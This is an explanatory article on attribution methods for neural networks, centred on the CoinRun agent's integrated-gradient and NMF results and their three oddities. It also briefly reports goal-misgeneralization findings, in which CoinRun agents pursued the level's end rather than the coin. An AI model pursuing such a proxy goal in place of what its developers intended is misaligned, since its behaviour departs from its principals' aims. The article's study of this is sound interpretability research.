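# Attribution pitfalls in neural networks: concentrated maps, unexpected signs and large residuals

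## How is a network's output divided among its inputs and channels?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model, one input, and one number the model computes from that input, such as an image classifier's score for the label "fireboat". It assigns each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a share of that number. It can also divide the number among quantities inside the model. People use attributions mostly to check what a model relies on. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that a model trained to classify questions by the type of answer they call for treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

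More than one way of dividing a network's output is defensible. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on mathematical choices that its users rarely see, such as how to define a feature's absence. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Interpreting an attribution therefore requires some knowledge of the arithmetic behind it.

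### Activations, channels and gradients

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually passes each sum through a nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations. A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, after which the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

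Many image models are convolutional, meaning they slide the same small set of weights across the whole image, so their activations keep a spatial layout. For one image, a layer's activations form a block with a height, a width and a number of channels. Each channel is a feature map with one activation per position, and each position corresponds to a patch of the image. Deep layers often have 256 or 512 channels. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) treats the activations at a position as a point in a space with one dimension per channel. An attribution to a convolutional layer has one number for every pair of position and channel. Adding these numbers over channels gives a heat map of the image, and adding them over positions gives a total for each channel.

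The gradient of the output contains one slope for each input or activation. Each slope is the rate at which the output would change if that number moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, and practitioners have long debugged linear models by looking at each weight times its feature value. The obvious extension to a network is gradient times input or, for a hidden layer, gradient times activation.

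Gradient times input can be badly wrong, because it uses only the slope at the input and ignores how the output reached its current value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, an effect usually called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. Yet x is the only input, so moving it from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole rise in the output.

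Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that gradient times activation can also overshoot a unit's output. For example, a unit that computes max(y − 1, 0) outputs zero until y passes 1. At y = 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times the output.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes along a path. It needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of signal. For images this is often an all-black picture, for text a vector of zeros. Write F for the network's output, x for the input and b for the baseline. The attribution to feature i is

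IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves straight from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope with respect to feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature i. This avoids both failures above. For the flattening function, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying by a change of 2 gives 1. For the threshold unit, the slope is 1 only on the last eleventh of the path, and 1/11 times 1.1 gives 0.1.

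That both answers equal the change in the output is no accident. Let g(α) = F(b + α(x − b)) be the output at each stage of the journey, so that g(0) = F(b) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the rate of change of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the slope for feature i:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b))

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives g(1) − g(0). On the right, each term of the sum turns into an integrated gradient. Hence

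Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(b)

This property, called completeness, means that the attributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. The derivation requires slopes to exist almost everywhere along the path. A ReLU has no slope at its kink, but the derivation still holds when the path only crosses kinks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a case where it fails. For max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), every point of the path lies on the kink, so the attribution is undefined.

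Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the path. Any reasonably smooth path from the baseline b to the input x gives the same sum. Suppose F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The straight path gives each feature 1/2. A path that changes x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ 0, because the output stays at zero while x₂ is zero, and gives x₂ the full 1.

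Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line on the grounds that only path methods satisfy a short list of desirable properties, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false as stated. Its proof borrows a theorem about cost sharing from economics, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative. Neither condition has to hold for neural networks. The claim does hold with one more requirement, that no attribution is negative when the output never falls along any path that moves every feature steadily from baseline to input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave four sets of properties, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods. The straight line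 is therefore a well-supported convention, but other paths are possible, and a correct total is not evidence that the individual attributions are right.

### What a positive or negative attribution asserts

In the linear model F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5, with input (2, 4) and a baseline of zero, the slopes are 3 and −2 everywhere. Averaging them along the path changes nothing, so each attribution is the weight times the feature value, which gives 6 for x₁ and −8 for x₂. These sum to −2, the difference between the output of 3 and the baseline output of 5. The constant 5 is not attributed to either feature because it is present at both ends of the path. If x₂ had been −4, its attribution would have been +8 with the same negative weight, because the sign depends on both the weight and which side of the baseline the feature is on.

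Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use completeness to interpret both the size and the sign of an attribution. An attribution of −8 to x₂ means that x₂ being 4 rather than 0 contributed −8 to the change in output between baseline and input. This holds for one input and one trained network. When the output at the baseline is close to zero, the change nearly equals the output, so people loosely describe attributions as shares of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues do this for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

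The sign of an attribution cannot be inferred from what a feature depicts or from its activation. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that grades diabetic eye disease. On one retinal scan, they found positive attribution around the edges of lesions and negative attribution inside them, although the whole lesion is a symptom. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that a ReLU never outputs a negative number but can raise or lower the final score, depending on the weights between it and the output.

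A feature's attribution can also differ from the change in output when that feature is removed. In the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each feature has an attribution of 1/2, but setting either one to zero removes the entire output. The two quantities agree when the features act additively, as in the linear example, but may not when they interact.

### The same division inside a hidden layer

Any layer through which all the information passes cuts the network in two. Write a for the layer's activations on a given input and G for the rest of the network, so that F(x) = G(a). Integrated gradients then applies to G just as it did to F. With a baseline of zero activation, the attribution to activation j is

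IGⱼ = aⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂aⱼ (αa) dα

and the attributions sum to G(a) − G(0). This is the form that researchers used for the agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. The path is a straight line in the space of activations, and its interior points need not be activations that any real image would produce.

Dhamdhere and colleagues define the conductance of a hidden unit as the amount of input attribution that flows through it. They start from integrated gradients on the input and use the chain rule to isolate the part that passes through the unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance is a path method on the hidden layer. As the input moves in a straight line from its baseline, the hidden activations trace a curve, and the method integrates gradients along that curve. In practice, one takes n steps and,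 for each unit, sums the gradient at each step times the change in the unit's activation since the previous step.

The two hidden-layer methods can disagree even when they share endpoints. Suppose an input x feeds two hidden units, a₁ = x and a₂ = x², and the output is a₁a₂. At x = 1, with a baseline of 0, the straight line in activation space gives each unit a share of 1/2. Along the curve that the activations follow, a₂ is smaller than a₁ until both reach 1, and the shares, which still sum to 1, are 1/3 for a₁ and 2/3 for a₂.

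The practical benefit of these refinements varies. Dhamdhere and colleagues used several measures to select the most important channels of an image classifier, then trained small classifiers on only those channels. With five channels, averaged over four sets of labels, conductance gave an accuracy of about 69% and gradient times activation about 57%. With twenty channels, the gap was about three points. Shrikumar and colleagues reset the most changed tenth of the units in a digit classifier to their baseline values and compared the change in output with the change that the attributions predicted. In the first convolutional layer, the mean error was 458.5 for the path method and 457.3 for a single gradient times the change in activation, a negligible difference. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, since saturation can still make the simpler product inaccurate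 elsewhere.

### Shapley values

A second way of dividing an output comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. The method adds features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. With two features there are two orders, and the Shapley value of feature 1 is φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]. The formula for φ₂ is the same with the labels exchanged, and the two values sum to v({1, 2}) − v(∅), so a form of completeness holds here as well. The formula doesn't specify how to compute v, and a network still needs some number as input for a missing feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even when both use the same zero baseline. Sundararajan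 and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at 0 when only one feature is present. They regard a preference for one result over the other as somewhat subjective.

### Compressing many channels into a few directions

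A layer with dozens or hundreds of channels yields too many numbers to look at. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined attribution with dimensionality reduction, which researchers had mostly pursued separately until then. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is a common tool for the reduction.

To apply NMF to activations, Collins and colleagues flatten the block of activations into a matrix A with one row for every position in every image and one column for every channel, which discards the spatial arrangement. NMF then approximates A as the product HW of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, chosen to minimize the sum of squared errors. The user chooses k, the number of rows in W. Each row of W is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of channels, and each row of H lists how much of every direction is present at one position. If the rows of A are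 (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the two directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reproduce all three exactly, with the amounts (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3).

NMF's results are readable because its entries can't be negative, which means its components can only add. Principal component analysis, the classical alternative, allows negative entries, so its components can cancel one another and are hard to interpret individually. Collins and colleagues applied NMF to photographs of a gymnast. With one direction, it covered most of the body; with two, it separated the midsection from the limbs; and with three, it distinguished arms from legs. A fourth direction picked out the beam.

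Factoring attributions instead of activations favours channels that matter to the output over channels that are merely active. But attributions can be negative, and NMF accepts only non-negative numbers. The researchers who analysed the CoinRun agent therefore split every row into a positive part and a negative part, and stacked both sets of rows in one matrix. A row (3, −1) becomes (3, 0) and (0, 1). The factorization then gives each position separate amounts for its positive and negative attribution, both in terms of the same directions. Subtracting the rebuilt negative part from the rebuilt positive part approximates the original signed row. One direction can therefore carry positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at another.

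### Two different remainders

This procedure can leave over two unrelated quantities. One is the completeness gap, which is the total that completeness requires minus the sum of the computed attributions. It arises because software replaces the integral with a finite number of steps. For F = x² at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the required total is 1. With ten equally spaced steps and the slope evaluated at the end of each, the computed attribution is 1.1, so the gap is −0.1. With a hundred steps, the gap shrinks to −0.01. With a single step, the method reduces to gradient times input, which gives 2 and a gap of −1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000, and they advise developers to check the sum every time.

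The dictionary residual is the part of an attribution vector that a small set of directions fails to rebuild. Suppose the attributions to four channels are (4, 2, 5, −5) and the dictionary holds the single direction (2, 1, 0, 0). The attributions sum to 6, and if that is exactly the required total, the completeness gap is zero. The best reconstruction is twice the dictionary's direction, (4, 2, 0, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 5, −5). This residual contains 10 of the 16 units of attribution in absolute value, but a check on totals would miss it because it sums to zero. A dictionary can also rebuild inaccurate attributions perfectly, so a small residual doesn't show that the attributions are accurate. More integration steps will close a completeness gap but won't reduce the dictionary residual. Reducing that requires more or better directions.

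## What went wrong with attribution in the CoinRun agent?

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game that researchers use to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. Under the rules in OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, each level has a single coin at its far end. The agent earns a fixed reward for collecting the coin and no reward for anything else. It dies if it hits an obstacle, such as a stationary buzzsaw or an enemy that walks left and right. Software generates every level at random, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a few.

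In 2020, five researchers trained a convolutional network to play CoinRun and examined it with integrated gradients and NMF. Most of the results made sense, with coins usually getting positive attribution and buzzsaws and enemies usually getting negative. The researchers also reported three oddities, which they said were reasons to interpret attributions with some care.

### The agent and its value function

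The network receives one 64 × 64 colour image at a time and has no memory. A still image cannot show motion, so the game draws two grey squares in the top left corner whose shades encode the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. Nine of the network's ten outputs form the policy, which gives the probabilities of the nine actions. The tenth is the value function, which estimates future reward, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per time step.

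Because the coin is the only reward, the value function is effectively the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay. An agent certain to reach the coin in 62 steps would have a value of about 94%. After the researchers trained the policy and value function together for around 2 billion time steps, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

The CoinRun agent's network was designed partly to make it easier to interpret. It has five convolutional layers, named 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a, followed by three layers that combine information from the whole image. No connections skip a layer, so everything the later layers use must pass through each earlier one. Integrated gradients at a hidden layer require this.

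All three oddities come from layer 2b, the third convolutional layer, where the method worked best. The researchers chose this layer because its channels responded to recognisable objects, while features at the other layers were much harder to interpret. They thought having few convolutional layers had helped by concentrating the object detectors in one place.

### How the researchers computed the attributions

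The researchers applied integrated gradients to layer 2b with a baseline of zero activation, so the attributions should sum to the frame's value minus G(0), the value that the later layers compute from zero activation. They reported that G(0) was of the same order as the average value, which they considered a good basis for comparison. With such a baseline, the total can be small or negative even when the frame's value is high. If G(0) were 0.9, for example, the attributions for a frame with a value of 0.85 would sum to −0.05, and individual attributions could be much larger in magnitude but mostly cancel.

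The CoinRun researchers approximated the integral with ten gradients, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which is fewer steps than Sundararajan and colleagues found were usually enough. The researchers didn't publish completeness gaps for their frames, so numerical error could have contributed to the oddities.

To find a small set of directions, the researchers collected a few thousand frames from the agent's play, computed value attributions for each, and applied NMF to the results. Most of the directions were close to one-hot, meaning each consisted almost entirely of one of the layer's 32 channels. NMF was in effect selecting the channels that mattered most to the value function. Their main illustration shows four directions, which they labelled buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

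The labels came from looking at the patches of real frames that activated each direction most strongly, which can mislead. The coin direction also responds to the speed square in the top left corner when the agent is moving right at full speed. Another direction, labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", is often active on platforms with no buzzsaw, although every example patch contained one. An attribution with a surprising sign may therefore belong to something other than the labelled object.

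### Ten pairs with most of the attribution

The first oddity was how concentrated the attribution was. In the main illustration, the ten largest position–channel pairs accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. The channels are the four NMF directions, so each position has four pairs. One pooling step before layer 2b halves the image's height and width to 32 × 32. If the convolutions pad the edges of the image in the usual way, there are 1,024 positions and 4,096 pairs, and ten pairs are about 0.24% of the total. Without padding, the grid would be 21 × 21, and ten pairs would be about 0.57% of 1,764.

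The researchers said this "might be explained by" the network recognising objects from small configurations of pixels, which could produce attribution at very few positions. They had come to suspect this after trying to synthesise images that would strongly activate particular channels. The technique works well on ordinary image classifiers, but here it produced only featureless clouds of colour. They thought the network might rely on small pixel configurations because CoinRun contains few visual patterns and demands little visual ability. They did not test whether this explained the attribution, and the next section considers other causes.

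Concentration also affected how the interface displays attribution. Isolated points are hard to compare by eye, so the full version spreads each attribution over nearby positions and uses the size of a coloured patch to show its strength. The displayed map is therefore smoother than the computed one, which makes magnitudes easier to judge but locations less precise.

### A buzzsaw with both signs

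In the same illustration, the buzzsaw direction has positive attribution at one position and negative at a neighbouring one. A buzzsaw can only harm the agent, so one would expect the attribution to be negative at both.

The architecture limits where the reversal can arise. After layer 2b, the network divides each channel into 2 × 2 blocks and replaces each block with the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The activations are never negative, so raising one can only raise its block's result, and all four positions in a block must have attributions of the same sign, or zero. Since the buzzsaw direction is close to a single channel, the two neighbouring positions almost certainly lie in different blocks, and the reversal comes from how later layers weight those blocks.

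The researchers' "best guess" was collinearity. When two features nearly always occur together, as coins and long walls do at the end of a level, a network can give one too much positive weight and offset it with negative weight on the other. The researchers suggested that correlations between nearby pixels could have the same effect. This fits the buzzsaw case better, because there a single feature has opposite signs at adjacent positions. They did not test the explanation by measuring correlations or retraining the network on less correlated levels, so it remains a conjecture.

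### Frames with unusual outputs

The third oddity appeared in unusual frames, which the researchers found by searching for time steps where an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. In two cases, the network had responded to an object that was not there, which the researchers called a hallucination. Each hallucination changed the value for a single time step. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw detector. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but most of the effect came from the agent's own image. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

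The frame was unusual because the value fell suddenly. A value of 85% is not extreme in itself, since an agent certain to finish in 162 steps would have the same value. Most features, including ones unrelated to buzzsaws, had significant attribution that was both positive and negative. The researchers said they had no good explanation for this and suggested only that features might be interacting in more complicated ways than usual.

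Such frames also often left a large dictionary residual, which the interface displays as an extra feature. The researchers thought this might be because NMF gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual frames have little influence on the directions. They did not test this by giving unusual frames more weight, and they gave no figures for the size of the residual or how often a large one occurred.

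It is unclear how common any of the three oddities is. The researchers described the frame in the main illustration as cherry-picked, and the hallucinations came from a search for errors. They described concentration as a general tendency and unexpected signs as exceptions, but gave no rates for either.

### Removing a feature from the network

The researchers tested some of their labels by editing the network. If the buzzsaw direction really carries information about buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them. Let v be a direction in the 32-dimensional space of channels. The edit changes the weights of the next convolutional layer so that it first replaces each incoming activation vector u with

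u − (u · v / ‖v‖²) v

which deletes the part of u that lies along v and keeps the rest. Because the directions were nearly one-hot, this was close to disconnecting a single channel. They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for left-moving enemies, and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
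|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind. This is good evidence that the direction carries information the agent uses to avoid buzzsaws. The other edit was a little less selective because it also raised failures from right-moving enemies from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, so some of these failures may involve an enemy that was moving left when the agent needed to react.

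When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible (last row of the table), the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit therefore produced only about 39% of the increase that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The researchers concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Since nothing bypasses layer 2b, that information must pass through other channels of the same layer, where the interface had not identified it.

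The edits do not resolve any of the three oddities. Each edit removes a direction at every position at once, so it cannot show whether the positive attribution at one position on a buzzsaw was correct. Its effect was also measured on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the policy, whereas the attributions were for the value function.

### Later work on CoinRun

No later study appears to have re-examined the three oddities in this agent. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, applied two other attribution methods to five different CoinRun agents, mainly to compare how widely their heat maps spread during training. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a similar five-layer network trained on Heist, a maze game with keys and locks. In that network, the same channels responded to several kinds of object at different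 strengths, so labeling each channel would have been less informative than in CoinRun.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provide the closest evidence in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for which they trained their own CoinRun agents. They mapped the gradient of the value function with respect to each pixel and also found the signs hard to understand. Buzzsaws sometimes appeared positive, so they used only the magnitudes. Surprising signs therefore occur in more than one trained network. But a pixel's gradient measures the effect of brightening that pixel slightly, which differs from an integrated gradient at layer 2b, so the two sets of signs may have different causes.

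In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin always lay beside the wall at the end. To test how much the coin matters, they also compared average values over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. This supports one premise of the collinearity explanation, that training gave the network little reason to distinguish the coin from its surroundings, but it doesn't show that collinearity reversed any sign.

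Members of the same group also ran the 2020 agent in levels with randomly placed coins. It ignored the coins and continued to the end, even though coins had positive attribution in ordinary levels. In the modified levels, coins generally no longer had positive attribution. This change in attribution may not be due to the coins' position alone, because the modified game came from a later version of CoinRun without the speed squares.

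Attribution to the value function can also be a poor guide to what an agent will do. Langosco and colleagues tested one of their agents on levels where it could walk through the end wall. The value was highest just before the wall, yet the agent kept going through it all 114 times it got that far.

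## Why does attribution gather on a few positions, and what does that show?

The CoinRun researchers suspected that attribution gathered on a few positions because the network recognises objects from small configurations of pixels. But attribution can also concentrate because of inactive units, pooling layers or the attribution formula, even when the network uses much of its input. Each cause supports a different conclusion about the network.

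### Measures of concentration

Suppose a layer has ten positions with attributions of 6, −5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Measures of concentration ignore the signs, so the relevant total is 20.

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-k share, the percentage of the total that comes from the k largest entries. Here the two largest entries make up 11 of 20, so the top-2 share is 55%. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports a top-10 share of more than 80% for CoinRun.

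*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses a second measure, the smallest fraction of cells that together hold at least half of the absolute attribution. In the example, the top cell holds 6 of the total 20 and the top two hold 11, so two of the ten cells are enough and the fraction is 0.2. Lower values mean more concentration.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, takes every cell into account. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, sort the d absolute attributions from smallest to largest, write s₍ₖ₎ for the k-th and S for their sum, and compute

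G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (s₍ₖ₎ / S) · (d − k + ½) / d

An even map scores 0, and a map with all its attribution in one cell scores 1 − 1/d. The example scores 0.51. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) defines a similar score, 1 − ‖a‖₁ / (√n ‖a‖₂), where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute attributions of n cells and ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The NObSP score for the same ten numbers is 0.28.

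Some of these measures depend on how many cells in the map have zero attribution. Adding ten more such cells leaves the top-two share at 55%, but the half-mass fraction falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.51 to 0.76. Scores from grids of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. The CoinRun illustration is concentrated by any of these measures. If its grid has 4,096 position–channel pairs, its half-mass fraction is at most 0.0024 and its Gini coefficient is about 0.80 or higher.

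### Few positions or few pixels?

A network can use many pixels and still produce a concentrated map at a hidden layer. In the CoinRun network, a unit in the first convolutional layer depends on 7 × 7 pixels. The pooling step widens this to 8 × 8, and the next two convolutions widen it to 16 × 16 and then 24 × 24. Each position in layer 2b can therefore depend on 576 pixels, about 14% of the image. A detector could use the whole patch and still respond at a single position. CoinRun frames also contain few objects, so a network with good object detectors would produce concentrated attribution however many pixels each detector used.

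The small-configurations explanation therefore needs separate evidence. After their attempts to synthesise images failed, Hilton and colleagues tried to make the network less dependent on fixed patterns by retraining it on randomly generated sprites, and also tried adding noise to the images. Neither change noticeably improved the synthesised images. The researchers thought that even the modified game could be solved by picking out small groups of pixels. They did not report whether attribution became less concentrated in the retrained networks, which would have been a more direct test.

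Even pixel-level attribution can fall on pixels that carry no useful information. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) tested other researchers' proposal that the scattered pixels in a noisy gradient map are crucial to the network's decision. They replaced the top left 10 × 10 corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random noise. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the original images, yet its gradient maps were nonzero in the corner. The researchers concluded that such maps can be misleading, but did not claim that all of the noise is irrelevant.

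This result mainly concerns the data. A nonzero gradient in the corner means that a small change there would alter the network's score, which may well be true. The network can be sensitive to the corner even though the corner contains no information about the correct label.

### Inactive units receive nothing

When a ReLU unit outputs zero, its activation equals the zero baseline, so its attribution is exactly zero even if the gradient is large. If a coin detector is active at 5 of 1,024 positions, its attribution is zero at the other 1,019, regardless of what the later layers do.

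Zero activations can be very common. Kim and colleagues developed a method that passes the gradient back only through units whose activation multiplied by its gradient exceeds a chosen percentile in their layer. On the image classifier Inception V4, raising the threshold from the 20th to the 80th percentile did not significantly change the maps. The researchers suggested that most activations were zero, so the threshold stayed near zero across that range.

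These blanks are correct relative to the baseline, but they can hide the effect of a feature's absence. Suppose a value function is 5 − 2a, where a is the activation of an enemy detector, and no enemy is in view, so a = 0. With a baseline of zero, the detector's attribution is zero. With a baseline of 0.5, its average activation, the attribution is (0 − 0.5) × (−2) = +1, because the value is higher with no enemy in view than at the detector's average activation. A zero baseline gives attribution only to features that are present, which makes the map sparser.

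### Pooling and strides

Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by dividing it into blocks and keeping the largest activation in each. Only that activation affects the block's output, so the gradient for the others is zero. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also assign zero to the others, because scaling all the activations down together does not change which one is largest.

Other kinds of pooling spread attribution more evenly. Average pooling takes the mean of the block, and L2 pooling, which the CoinRun network uses, takes the square root of the sum of squares. The table gives each activation's share of the block's attribution, computed with integrated gradients and a zero baseline.

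| Activation | Max-pooling | L2 pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 44.5% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Max-pooling alone cannot explain extreme concentration. With non-overlapping 2 × 2 blocks, up to one position in four can still receive attribution, or 256 of 1,024 in each channel.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) used Fourier analysis to measure how pooling affects the share of fine-grained variation in gradient maps from two older image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In ResNet50, the gradient developed a checkerboard pattern after max-pooling, and fine-grained variation jumped at each pooling step between blocks of layers. An untrained ResNet50 behaved similarly, so the pattern came from the architecture, not training.

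A third version of ResNet50 used average pooling in place of both the max-pooling and the strided convolutions, and the pattern was much weaker. Because both changed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of max-pooling. VGG16 gives a cleaner test because its convolutions have no stride, and the results were similar. Moving the pooling window one position at a time also introduced less fine-grained variation than moving it two or four.

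The experiments of Muzellec and colleagues show that pooling can make neighbouring positions look very different in importance, but not that it concentrates attribution on a few objects. A checkerboard pattern, for example, varies between neighbouring positions but can cover an entire image.

Convolutions can also cause this unevenness when their stride is greater than one, so the kernel skips positions as it moves across the image. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example with a 16 × 16 image of ones and a 2 × 2 kernel whose weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. With a stride of 2, the kernel's placements do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every 2 × 2 block and −1 for the fourth, although the image is uniform. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the edge is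 multiplied by all four weights and has a gradient of 2.

The network multiplies that pixel by −1, so the −1 is not a numerical error. But interpreting the pattern as something in the image would be a mistake.

Hilton and colleagues designed the CoinRun network to avoid some of these effects. They replaced max-pooling with L2 pooling to make the gradients more continuous. They also made the pooling windows as wide as their stride, so that each position belongs to exactly one window. With windows three positions wide and a stride of 2, some positions would belong to four windows, others to two and others to one, which would impose a grid pattern on the gradient. The architecture they list also has no strided convolutions.

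Winner-take-all pooling and uneven strides therefore cannot explain the concentration in CoinRun, but several other causes could. Inactive units still receive no attribution, and L2 pooling divides each block's attribution in proportion to the squares of the activations, so an activation of 1.0 receives 100 times as much as one of 0.1. The 80% figure also describes the attributions after NMF had reduced 32 channels to four directions, which may have removed many small contributions. Counting the active positions in each channel would show how much of the concentration is due to inactive units, but Hilton and colleagues did not report this count.

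### How redundancy hides reliance

When a network has more than one way to detect something, a concentrated map may show only one of them. Suppose the output is the larger of two detectors' readings, 1.0 and 0.9. The gradient is 1 for the first detector and 0 for the second, and integrated gradients assign the entire output to the first. Removing the first detector lowers the output by only 0.1, because the output then equals the second detector's reading. Removing the second alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 1.0.

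The attributions satisfy completeness, so checking their sum would not reveal the problem, but computing Shapley values would. The first detector adds 1.0 when it comes first in the order and 0.1 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The second detector gets the remaining 0.45.

The edited CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after losing its main buzzsaw direction, which shows that backup detectors occur in practice. A network doesn't have to combine them with a maximum. If the output is a₁ + a₂ capped at 1, and both activations are 1, integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each, although removing either one has no effect. Redundancy can therefore make an evenly spread map misleading, as well as a concentrated one, where the backup detector may not appear at all.

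### What smoothing gains and loses

A common remedy for scattered attribution is to replace each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the row 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 becomes 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. The total is still 4, but the largest cell's share falls from 100% to 50%, and two positions that had no attribution now have some. Despite this spreading, the CoinRun interface uses smoothing because it makes strengths easier to judge by eye.

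Smoothing signed attributions can also make them cancel. Under the same weights, the row 0, 4, −4, 0 becomes 1, 1, −1, −1, so the total absolute attribution falls from 8 to 4. A buzzsaw with opposite signs at neighbouring positions would look less important than it was. Smoothing positive and negative attributions separately avoids the cancellation, but the two colours then overlap.

Muzellec and colleagues filtered fine detail out of the gradient before computing attributions. For each combination of network and method, they chose the filter that gave the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 images, then tested it on other images. A map scores high if restoring its top-ranked pixels quickly raises the network's confidence and removing them quickly lowers it. On ResNet50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients. One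 method that already scored well fell from 0.36 to 0.35. With very heavy filtering, the maps became too diffuse to interpret.

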